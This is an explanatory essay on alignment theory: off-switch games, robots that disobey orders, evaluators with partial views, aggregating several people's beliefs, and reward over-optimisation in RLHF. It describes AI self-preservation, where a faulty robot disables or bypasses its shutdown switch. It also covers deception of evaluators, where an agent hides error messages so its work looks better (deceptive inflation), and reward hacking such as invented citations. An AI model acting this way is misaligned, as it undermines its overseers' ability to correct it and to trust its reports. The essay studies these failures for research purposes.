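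Deference therefore requires enough doubt about the goal and enough trust in the person. It can also fail if the robot has another way to get the same information. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the robot may then prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a robot can always defer to a rational person who knows everything relevant, but may have a reason to disable the switch if each sees only part of the situation.

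Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) that robots should sometimes disobey. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over in the snow but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident. In their model, a person gives an order at each step and the robot decides whether to follow it. They prove that if the robot has a correct model and the person makes mistakes, a robot that acts on its best estimate of the person's goal does at least as well, on average, as one that always obeys. The more mistakes the person makes, the greater its eventual advantage over the obedient robot.

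They then give the robot a wrong model. A wrong β doesn't change the best action for a robot that uses the single goal with the highest likelihood, because the error only rescales its estimate. It can change the actions of a fully Bayesian robot, which is optimal when the model is correct, because β determines how much weight the orders get relative to the prior.

Leaving out a feature the person cares about is more dangerous than including an irrelevant one. Suppose three actions score −1, 0 and 1 on both of the features the robot knows about. No weights on those features make the middle action the single best one. If the person orders it because it is quieter, and the robot's model doesn't include quietness, the robot can only treat the order as a mistake. In simulations with ten relevant features, robots whose models lacked some of them disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot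 that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but eventually still did better than the robot that always obeyed.

Milli and colleagues also propose a way to detect missing features. With a correct model, the maximum-likelihood robot should nearly always agree with the first order it receives. The robot therefore obeys every order for a trial period and calculates how often it would have obeyed if each order had been its first. If that rate is well below 100%, it keeps obeying permanently. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

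### When a faulty model ignores the off switch

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that these results protect people only when the robot's model is sound, whereas an off switch is meant for when the model is wrong. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original form of the assistance game.) In his example, a safe plan is worth 1, and a risky plan is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on what the person wants. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which makes the robot value the risky plan at 2 or 54. A robot with this error always takes the risky plan. In 5 per cent of cases, that plan is worth −50 to the person, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the person can expect a loss whatever they tell the robot.

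Letting the person order a shutdown partway through the plan doesn't help. The faulty reward function ranks carrying on above shutting down, no matter what the person wants, so the robot can explain the order only as a mistake. Its planning model P may correctly predict that the person will give the order, but its goal model Q gives the order no weight. The earlier theorems don't apply because they assume that the robot's beliefs about the person's goal are correct.

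If the designer hard-codes the robot to obey a shutdown order, the person can get an expected value of 0.9 by asking for the safe plan and shutting down any robot that starts the risky one. But the faulty robot will bypass the point where the switch works if it can. Compensating the robot for what it loses by shutting down works if avoiding the switch leaves it slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding the switch leaves it slightly better off, for example by letting it reuse the switch's parts.

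Carey also doubts that the trial period is a reliable test. Suppose the robot's model treats two different actions as one, and the robot always performs the worse of the two. During the trial it predicts every order correctly. If the better action is shutting down, the robot passes the trial and then ignores shutdown orders permanently. He recommends attaching a small shutdown module, which engineers can verify separately, to a goal-learning robot that has no incentive to remove it.

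This weakens the case for relying on uncertainty as a safety mechanism, but it doesn't refute the case for disobedience when the model is right. Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience until their models improve. Later work has narrowed the conditions but not removed them. The guarantee in *Human Control* (2023) that such a robot will obey a shutdown request requires, among other things, that the robot already knows the person's values from its observations and that the person doesn't request shutdown needlessly.

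### When the agent sees more than its evaluator

The people in these examples know what the robot is doing. An evaluator often sees only a log or a video, while the agent's planning model P includes everything that happened out of view. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a learner assumes that people saw everything they rated. The evaluator rates what they believe happened, based on what they observed, but the learner treats the rating as a judgement of what actually happened. The agent then maximises how good its behaviour looks to the evaluator.

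In their main example, an agent has installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1. It can stop there or try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. Success brings the total to 11 and failure brings it to −4. The agent can also suppress error messages. In the version Lang and colleagues tested, this lowers the total for a failure to −5. A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping. If the evaluator believes with probability h that such a log hides a failure, they rate it at 1 − 6h.

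| Action | Real value, 50% chance of success | Apparent value, h = 0.5 | Real value, 10% chance of success | Apparent value, h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install with errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install with errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |

When success is fairly likely and the evaluator is only moderately suspicious, the agent hides its errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: a policy looks better than the best policy and makes the evaluator overestimate it by more. When success is unlikely and the evaluator is very suspicious, the agent should stop, but stopping looks like a cover-up. So it attempts an installation that will probably fail and leaves the errors visible. This is overjustification, in which a policy reduces the evaluator's underestimate but achieves less real value. More suspicion prevents deceptive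 inflation once h exceeds 5/6, but it causes overjustification.

They prove that these failures are general. If each state always produces the same observation, the policy that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The problem would disappear if the evaluator reasoned perfectly and knew exactly what policy the agent was following. Such an evaluator could judge the policy correctly on average without seeing any logs, but nobody rating a new system meets those conditions.

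### Modelling what the evaluator believes

A learner that is given the evaluator's beliefs about each log can attach the rating to the behaviour the evaluator imagined instead of the real behaviour. Lang and colleagues tested this correction with a simulated evaluator in four settings, including the two in the table. Ordinary learning never found the best action, while the corrected version found it in three of the four settings.

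The correction failed in the setting with a 50 per cent chance of success, where the agent went on hiding errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so ratings of that log give only an average of the values of the two cases. A reward function that assigns a very high value to success with errors suppressed can fit the ratings as well as the true one does. No amount of feedback would remove this ambiguity. Lang and colleagues prove that, without such ambiguity, a small mistake about the evaluator's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values.

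Nobody can write down an evaluator's beliefs about every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of a few features, such as whether code is valid or contains a security vulnerability. In one of their examples, an evaluator rates four pieces of code and misses the only vulnerability. The ratings are then consistent with a goal that rewards vulnerabilities. Adding one piece of code in which the evaluator does notice a vulnerability removes this ambiguity. The evaluator believes that this code differs from the code with the missed vulnerability only in being vulnerable, so subtracting one rating from the other gives the value the evaluator places on a vulnerability. The learner can use even a mistaken rating if it knows about the mistake.

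Lang and Forré also relax the requirement to know the evaluator's beliefs exactly. A broader model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and ratings the true model allows, and if the ratings still single out one answer within it. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model but haven't tested the idea.

Better inference may still leave a conflict. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) considers a person who specifies a reward function using their own model of a task, while the robot plans with a different model. If the person is wrong about which button leads to the goal, the reward function that produces the behaviour they expect has to favour the wrong button. The paper proves that in some cases every reward function that works in the person's model makes the robot behave in a way the person didn't want.

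## Whether a machine should act on its own beliefs or the person's

Even a machine that has learned a person's goals perfectly must predict the results of its actions, and its predictions may differ from the person's. The obvious design is for the machine to score outcomes by the person's utilities but predict them with its own probabilities, which may be better informed. In *Policy Alignment*, Abram Demski argues that the machine should use the person's probabilities as well. He wrote the essay after Armstrong challenged him to give examples of a machine that optimises a person's utility function without being aligned with that person.

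### Two ways to score an action

Let u be the person's utility function, P the machine's probabilities and H the person's. (Demski writes U_H, P_R and P_H.) Let e be the machine's information when it acts, and let e→a mean that the machine responds to that information with action a. A value-learning machine takes the action that maximises

Σₛ P(s | e→a) · u(s)

and a policy-aligned machine takes the action that maximises

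Σₛ H(s | e→a) · u(s)

Both formulas are "updateless", meaning that the machine chooses the response to e that would have looked best before it observed e. This usually gives the same answer as updating on e first and then choosing.

If the cleaning robot's owner wants a hygienic room but wrongly believes that bleach works better than soap, the value-learning robot buys soap. The policy-aligned robot buys bleach, unless the owner would take the robot's choice of soap as a sign that soap is better.

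Demski's basic argument is that people want a helper to do what they prefer, and their preferences depend on their probabilities and utilities together. Because different pairs of probabilities and utilities can produce the same choices, he doubts that a person's utility function means much on its own. The sandwich drone, for example, might learn that its customer gives "at home" a probability of 0.9 and values any correct delivery at 1. It might instead learn an equivalent description, in which the probability is 0.1 and a correct delivery is worth 9 at home and 1/9 at the office. Suppose the drone's own probability for "at home" is 0.2. Under the first description, it flies to the office, which has an expected value of 0.8, compared with 0.2 for the house. Under the second, it flies to the house, which has an expected value of 1.8, compared with 0.09 for the office. A policy-aligned drone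 flies to the house under both descriptions.

Shah (2018) disagreed with the essay in *Alignment Newsletter #13* but thought he had probably misunderstood it. In the comments under the essay, he accepted the point about choices but suggested that a real difference remains, because new information changes probabilities but not an idealised utility function.

### Three disagreements

Demski's first case uses a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a predictor that is always right, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $10. On heads, it pays you $1,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Once you have seen tails, paying gains you nothing. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 10 = $495, so an updateless agent pays.

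Suppose Omega uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, and asks for the $10 if the digit is odd. The person knows only the first hundred digits and gives odd and even equal probability, so paying is still worth $495 under H. The machine has had a million digits in memory since it was switched on. If the digit is odd, paying is worth −$10 under P, and a value-learning machine refuses although the person would want it to pay. If Omega approaches the person instead, the machine may try to stop them from taking part.

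Shah thought that preventing a sure loss was the right thing to do. He also found it strange that someone who would refuse to pay if they knew the digit should want a machine that does know it to pay. Demski conceded that the case won't convince anyone who wouldn't pay in the ordinary version, and offered another example. Omega puts $1,000 in a box if it predicts that the machine will take only half the contents, and $10 otherwise. If the machine's built-in theorems already settle what is in the box, the machine sees no reason to leave half. It takes everything and gets $10, whereas a machine that left half would have got $500. Shah replied that a value-learning machine with a good decision theory could also get the $500, as long as its prior didn't include the proof of what is in the box. Demski agreed that including the proof was the problem. The example therefore shows the risk of putting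 too much into a machine's prior, and Demski's remedy is to use the person's prior instead.

Demski's second case is a machine that starts with too little knowledge. It has a Solomonoff prior, which gives some probability to every environment a computer could simulate and favours the simpler ones. An updateless machine keeps weighing worlds by this prior even after it has seen which one it is in. Suppose a strange world has ten times the prior weight of ours, and its inhabitants offer to raise u by 1 there if the machine serves their alien values here, which lowers u by 5. The machine accepts, because 10 × 1 is more than 1 × 5. Demski thinks this particular bargain is improbable but finds it plausible that some weird worlds outweigh ours. A policy-aligned machine would accept only if people approved of the deal.

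In the third case, which involves no predictors or aliens, a plan is worth 10 if it works and −100 if it fails, and nobody has time to test it. Under P, the plan has a 0.99 chance of working, so its expected value is 8.9. Under H, it has a 0.1 chance, so its expected value is −89. The value-learning machine goes ahead and the policy-aligned machine doesn't.

Demski thinks holding back is right here, but that depends on how much anyone should trust the machine. If the machine's estimate is correct with probability r, and the person's is correct otherwise, the plan is worth 8.9r − 89(1 − r), which is positive only if r is above about 0.91. Demski also allows that a value-learning machine might avoid this situation by setting up safeguards in advance, if it knew that people want to be involved in big decisions about their future.

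### The winning lottery ticket

Acting on a person's beliefs looks wasteful when the machine's are better. Shah gives the example of a machine that knows the winning lottery numbers but can't explain how it knows them. It should buy the ticket, even though its owner would object.

Demski answers that it depends on whether the owner trusts the machine about lotteries. H is conditional on the machine's information, so the owner is judging a policy of buying whenever the machine is sure a ticket will win. Suppose a ticket costs $1 and pays $1 million. If the owner thinks the machine is right one time in a thousand when it is sure, each such ticket has an expected profit of $999, and the owner wants the machine to buy. Only an owner who thinks it is right less than once in a million would object. Demski sees no sense in building a machine to act in ways that people have good reason to think unreliable.

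Demski gives a similar answer to the general complaint that human beliefs are bad, which he considers partly true. If a person trusts some algorithm more than their own judgement, a policy-aligned machine can use the algorithm's predictions. It can also search through more plans than the person could, so it does more than imitate them. Shah had first read the proposal as imitation. Demski acknowledges that people can easily be wrong about which algorithms to trust.

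One commenter doubts that such a machine could even pass on a correct answer. The owner has no particular reason to believe any one string of words, so uttering that string looks useless by the owner's probabilities. The machine could avoid this by treating "tell me the right answer" as a single action, but it could then treat "do the right thing" the same way and would again be free to act on its own beliefs. Demski said he would try to write up a proof that the machine can do what he thinks it can. He raises a related difficulty himself. If e is a huge stream of data that no person could understand, H gives the machine little guidance on what to do with it.

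Shah would be satisfied with a machine that had the true utility function and the true probabilities, even if it couldn't justify them to anyone, though he doubts this is achievable. Demski would not call that machine aligned, because people would have no reason to trust it and might reasonably want to shut it down. They disagree partly about what alignment is for, since Shah judges a machine by how well things turn out and Demski by whether people have good grounds to trust it beforehand.

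Wei Dai, who suggested the name "policy alignment", thought the essay had missed the main question, which is what probabilities are. If they measure something objective, such as how real each possible world is, the machine should use its greater intellect to find the correct ones. If they measure how much a person cares about each world, perhaps it should learn and use that person's. Dai also didn't want a machine to adopt his own probabilities uncritically, because he was too confused about what they should be. Demski replied that someone who recognises this confusion expects to change their mind when they hear good philosophical arguments. A machine that uses their probabilities would take that into account, and might work hard to find such arguments. But Demski accepts his proposal only as far as he accepts updateless decision theory, and he isn't sure that anyone's present beliefs are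 worth locking in forever.

A policy-aligned machine still needs beliefs of its own, because it has to estimate H and u. It does this with a goal model Q, which can be wrong about what a person believes as well as what they want. Demski thinks the danger is smaller than before, because a machine that knows people would strongly object to a plan won't carry it out, however confident it is. A disaster would therefore require a bad estimate of the people. Lang and Forré model an evaluator's beliefs to interpret feedback, but some ambiguity about the evaluator's values can remain. Policy alignment can tolerate part of that ambiguity. For example, a robot that can't tell whether its owner likes the smell of bleach or believes it cleans well buys bleach in either case.

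The machine might also change the person's beliefs. Shah worried that if a machine can win approval by explaining its plan, it is aligned to something it can manipulate. The formula gives some protection, since it scores an explanation using the person's present beliefs, not the beliefs the explanation would produce. Another commenter would compromise by having the machine act on its own beliefs but ask for clarification when its choice differs too much from what policy alignment recommends. That seems sensible when there is time to ask, but in Demski's third case there isn't.

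### Averaging the beliefs of several people

A machine that serves several people has to combine their beliefs and goals. It could average their probabilities, separately average their utilities, and maximise the resulting expected utility. Suppose Ann and Ben share a robot that can dye a faded carpet. The dye will come out blue or green, and leaving the carpet faded is worth 0 to both.

| | Ann | Ben | Average |
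|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of blue | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Utility of blue | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Utility of green | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Value of dyeing the carpet | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.5 |

Both owners want the robot to dye the carpet, but a robot that follows the averages won't. This violates the Pareto principle, which requires a group to prefer one option to another if every member does. Giving Ann nine-tenths of the weight in both averages would fix this case, but the principle would still be violated in others. The economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that, under some further conditions, no method that combines beliefs and utilities separately can respect the Pareto principle unless one person dictates the result. Philippe Mongin proved a related theorem in 1995. As *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) summarises it, when people differ in both beliefs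 and tastes, only a dictatorship can satisfy the Pareto principle and also maximise expected utility.

But the robot may be right to ignore this agreement. Ann and Ben want the dye for opposite reasons, and at least one of them is badly mistaken about the result. Economists call such agreement spurious unanimity. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No‐Betting‐Pareto Dominance*, argue that trade based on different tastes is desirable because tastes can't be wrong, but that trade based on incompatible beliefs may mean somebody has made a mistake. They therefore count one option as better than another only if everyone prefers it and a single set of beliefs could justify each person's preference. If the probability of blue is p, the dye is worth 3p − 2 to Ann and 1 − 3p to Ben. Ann's figure is positive only if p is above 2/3, and Ben's only if p is below 1/3, so the dye fails the test.

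The test doesn't catch every misleading agreement. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) discusses a problem that Mongin and Marcus Pivato call complementary ignorance. Suppose three horses are equally likely to win a race until Ann learns that horse 1 will lose and Ben learns that horse 2 will. Each now gives horse 3 a probability of 1/2. Both would prefer a bet that pays $1.10 if horse 1 or horse 2 wins to one that pays $1 if horse 3 wins, and a shared belief could justify that preference. Yet their combined information shows that horse 3 will win. Instead of averaging their probabilities, multiplying and rescaling them would reveal this, because any horse that either person has ruled out gets a probability of 0.

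According to *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), spurious unanimity can arise even among people who take the same range of probabilities seriously, because they may rely on different probabilities within that range. In *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson argue that the no-betting test may be too narrow for people who don't have precise probabilities.

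A decision-maker may also doubt a unanimous panel of experts. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) considers an act that yields 1 in two states and −2 in a third. Experts who all give the third state a probability below 1/3 will favour the act, but a decision-maker who thinks they are all too optimistic may reasonably act on its own beliefs and refuse. This is Demski's third case with a panel of experts in place of one person.

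### A bet over a cake

Demski's idea grew out of a conversation with Andrew Critch, who had studied what happens if a shared machine respects each person's beliefs completely. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) describes Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. The cake may look red or green to the robot's sensor. Alice assigns a probability of 0.9 to red, and Bob assigns 0.9 to green.

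Splitting the cake is worth 20 to each of them. Suppose instead that the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Alice values this policy at 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob, so both prefer it. A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their expected utilities can't adopt this policy. Whatever colour it sees, it gives Bob everything if Alice's weight is below 1/3, gives Alice everything if her weight is above 2/3, and splits the cake in between. Critch shows that breaking ties by colour at exactly 1/3 or 2/3 doesn't help, because one of them still expects no more than 20.

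Critch proves that a policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for both people by their own lights, only if it changes the weights as evidence arrives. If o is what the machine has observed, it must choose the action a that maximises

Σⱼ wⱼ · Hⱼ(o | past actions) · Eⱼ[uⱼ | o, a]

Here wⱼ is person j's starting weight, and Eⱼ is an average under that person's own probabilities Hⱼ. Each person's weight grows or shrinks according to how well their beliefs predicted what the machine saw. With equal starting weights, the cake works out as follows:

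| Colour seen | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | Score for giving Alice the cake | Score for splitting it | Score for giving Bob the cake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.9 | 0.1 | 27 | 20 | 3 |
| Green | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3 | 20 | 27 |

The proof treats the weights as probabilities, as if a hidden coin decided both whose account of the world is true and whose utility function is right. Critch calls the coin a fiction. A Pareto optimal machine acts like a single agent that doesn't know how the coin landed and updates by Bayes' rule, so its planning model and goal model agree. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the rule reduces to the fixed weighted sum that the economist John Harsanyi recommended.

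The cake bet fails the no-betting test. If red has probability p, Alice gains only if p is above 2/3 and Bob only if p is below 1/3. Whatever p is, the bet lowers the sum of their utilities from 40 to 30, and if p is 1/2, each can expect 15 instead of 20. A robot whose own planning model predicts the colour can also predict who will lose. So a designer who cares about how people actually fare has a reason to refuse the bet and split the cake. Critch allows such bets because two countries, for example, may not agree to share a machine unless the deal looks good to both, and might build competing machines instead.

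Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, simulated this kind of agent on a grid that represents a frozen lake. One person wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move fails with probability 0.2. When moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each success multiplied the first person's weight relative to the second's by 1/0.8 = 1.25. After eight successes, this ratio had grown by a factor of about 6, and the agent turned towards goal 1. When moves could fail, the agent's first move failed. The first person had considered this impossible, so their weight fell to 0 and could never recover.

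The experiment illustrates the theorem but does little to show that people would accept the results. Desai and colleagues also estimated the losing side's expectations at each step. The second person expected a good chance of success until the agent turned, when their expectations dropped sharply. Desai and colleagues note that someone in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating. The rule also rewards people only for predicting what the machine observes, so someone who is right about the colour of cakes can gain influence over unrelated decisions.

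Pareto optimality doesn't make a deal fair, since a machine that serves only Alice is Pareto optimal. Critch's theorem also doesn't determine what the starting weights should be. People may also gain by misreporting their beliefs. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* cites a result by Eric Bahel and Yves Sprumont that a rule can respect unanimity and give nobody a reason to lie only if, in each state of the world, a single person decides the outcome.

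Critch's theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice knows that Bob has seen something she hasn't, his confidence in green is evidence for green. She may then do better by trading some of her weight for his information than by betting against him.

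## Optimising a language model against a learned reward model

Developers of language models also have to combine many people's judgements, and usually do so by fitting a single reward model to all of them. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model chooses the answer and a separate network scores it, so the language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

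### From comparisons to a trained policy

RLHF starts from a reference policy, a language model that already follows instructions fairly well. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) divides the rest of the process into three steps.

1. The reference policy writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people mark the one they prefer.
2. Developers fit a reward model r(x, y), which gives a score to answer y to prompt x. They assume that people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))).
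3. The policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The assumption in step 2 is the Boltzmann rule for a choice between two options. An answer that scores 1 point more than another should win 73 per cent of comparisons, and one that scores 3 points more should win 95 per cent.

Step 3 moves the policy away from the answers that people compared. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that RLHF therefore differs from ordinary training on examples. To limit the movement, developers subtract a penalty, so that the policy π maximises

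E_π[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, D is the KL divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The method is popular because it works. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), raters in a 2022 study preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to a 175-billion-parameter model without comparable training.

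### How far the analogy with P and Q goes

The reward model is a goal model Q, and its score is the goal estimate for a history made up of a prompt and an answer. Some of its errors arise because the raters can't see everything that matters, and others because there are too few comparisons. The policy takes the planner's place. Because the policy is trained on the scores of finished answers, training favours the behaviour of a final-estimate agent.

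But the policy doesn't have to plan. A language model may invent a citation just because answers with citations scored well in training, without predicting anything about the reward model. Its counterpart to P is what it has learned about the world, such as whether the cited case exists. Researchers can test whether that knowledge conflicts with the score of a particular answer, but the training objective doesn't use that knowledge.

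The reward model also usually stays fixed during training, so the policy, unlike the chess agent, can't change its goal model by falsifying evidence. It can only find answers that the reward model already scores too highly.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the objective has an exact solution. Define

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives log π_ref(y) = log π\*(y) − r(y)/β + log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives

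E_π[r] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z − β · D(π ‖ π\*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π, and the second is never positive, so the objective is highest when π = π\*. The optimal policy has the same form as a tempered posterior, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r) as the likelihood and 1/β as the learning rate.

Suppose the reference policy's sound answers to a prompt all score 0, and one answer in 100 has a flaw, such as an invented citation. The flawed answer should score slightly below 0, but the reward model gives it 3.

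| β | Share of flawed answers | Average score | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.03 | 0 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 17% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 2.41 | 3.2 |
| 0.25 | 99.9% | 3.00 | 4.6 |

Halving the penalty β from 1 to 0.5 makes flawed answers usual rather than occasional, because the odds of a flawed answer grow by a factor of exp(3/β). Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the true reward a policy loses by training on the wrong scores depends on the same factor, exp(error/β). They also show that the rise in average score equals β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the original and trained models. At β = 1 these divergences are 0.33 and 0.14, and their sum matches the rise of 0.48 to within rounding.

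A policy's KL divergence from the reference policy can be small even when nearly all its answers are flawed. If a policy gives only answers from a class that has probability q under the reference policy, its divergence is at least log(1/q), which is 4.6 nats when q is one in 100 and 13.8 nats when q is one in a million. A limit on KL divergence therefore protects best against errors that are extremely rare in the reference policy's answers.

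Best-of-n selection has the same weakness, even though it doesn't train the policy. It draws n answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. In the example, it returns a flawed answer 15 per cent of the time with n = 16 and 63 per cent with n = 100.

### Reward over-optimisation

Real reward models also contain useful information, so training against them usually improves answers before making them worse. Suppose 50 per cent of the reference answers are ordinary and worth 0, 49 per cent are good and worth 1, and 1 per cent are flawed and worth −1. The reward model scores the ordinary and good answers correctly but gives the flawed ones a score of 3.

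| β | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.93 | −0.05 |
| 0.25 | 2.97 | −0.97 |

Researchers call this pattern reward over-optimisation. On the reference answers, the reward model's scores have a high correlation of 0.73 with true value. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the highest-scoring answer is also the worst but has a reference probability of only 2 per cent.

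Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurements. Collecting enough human comparisons would have cost too much, so they let a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and measured the gold score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

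d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n, and d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b depend on the proxy and its training data. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back where it started at d = a/b. Gao and colleagues chose that formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

Proxy reward models that were larger or trained on more comparisons led to better gold scores, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The gold scores of two policies of different sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence and only had the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

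They also show that simple random noise can't explain the decline. If true quality and the reward model's error are independent and both follow normal distributions, each extra point of score brings a fixed fraction of a point of quality, so quality never falls as the score rises. The errors must follow a different distribution, or be largest on the answers that optimisation selects.

### Measurements since 2024

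The decline occurs even without a separate reward model. Some methods train a policy directly on people's comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits the win rates of those policies. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that over-optimisation is consistent across training methods and model sizes.

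Accuracy can also start to fall early in training while the proxy reward rises. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), the proxy reward of a model trained on legal reasoning rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45 of 476, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. In a larger test after training, 141 of 320 answers had gone from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations.

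Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how large a KL budget a given amount of data can support. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain in true reward is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of the relevant ones. If p is one in a thousand, 300,000 comparisons support a budget of about 6.4. Doubling the data raises that by only about 0.7.

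Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). The best gold score was roughly a constant plus a multiple of √log M. For the smallest proxy, a multiple of log M fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that extra data bring rapidly diminishing returns. The researchers selected or reweighted the reference policy's answers, and did not train a new policy or use human raters.

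Training may also fall short because of the method used. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared several methods with the highest average score possible at each KL divergence, on summarisation and safety tasks. Best-of-n came close to that limit, but three common training methods fell well below it. Approaching the limit at high divergence took almost 10,000 draws per prompt, which is too many for everyday use.

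### When errors have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score as V + X, where V is an answer's true value and X is the reward model's error. They show that the outcome of optimising this score depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every decaying exponential function of x.

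Suppose reference answers have a heavy tail of scores, with a 1/t² chance of scoring above t. A policy could copy the reference policy 99 times in 100 and otherwise give an answer that scores above 1,000. This would raise the average score by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence of about 0.08. If the policy instead gave an answer that scores above 1,000,000 once in 100,000 times, the average would again rise by about 10 or more, but the divergence would be only about 0.00015. Almost every answer stays the same, so if the high scores come from errors, the true value hardly changes. With a light tail, in which the chance of scoring above t is e^(−t), both policies would have a KL divergence of about 10.

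Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed score, a policy can reach any average score at any positive KL divergence, however small. Z in the formula for the best policy is then infinite at every β, so no best policy exists. Training won't necessarily find policies that combine very high scores with tiny divergences, and developers can rule them out by capping the score.

They also prove that if X and V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the true value of the best policy grows without limit as the penalty shrinks. The two reward models they examined looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of these models would overrate. Producing the highest-scoring text from that search 1 per cent of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, for a divergence of 13.35.

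However, a light-tailed score doesn't prove that the errors are light-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues think errors and quality probably aren't independent in practice. In the examples above, no answer scores more than 3, yet a weak penalty ruins the policy because the error occurs only on flawed answers.

### Why a low average error is not enough

Developers usually test a reward model on answers like those in its training data. In the first example, the average squared error on reference answers is 0.01 × 3² = 0.09, which looks small, but if a policy gives only flawed answers, the reward model is off by 3 on every one.

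Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) make this precise in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* with a quantity called coverage, the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the answers that a policy π gives. For the policy that gives only flawed answers, coverage is 1/0.01 = 100. If ε² is the reward model's average squared error on reference answers, its average error on the answers of a policy with coverage C can be as large as √(C · ε²), which here is √(100 × 0.09) = 3. Huang and colleagues prove that no selection method can avoid this problem entirely. For any method and any attainable C of at least 16, there is a case in which the method does worse than some policy with coverage of at most C, by at least √(C · ε²)/4.

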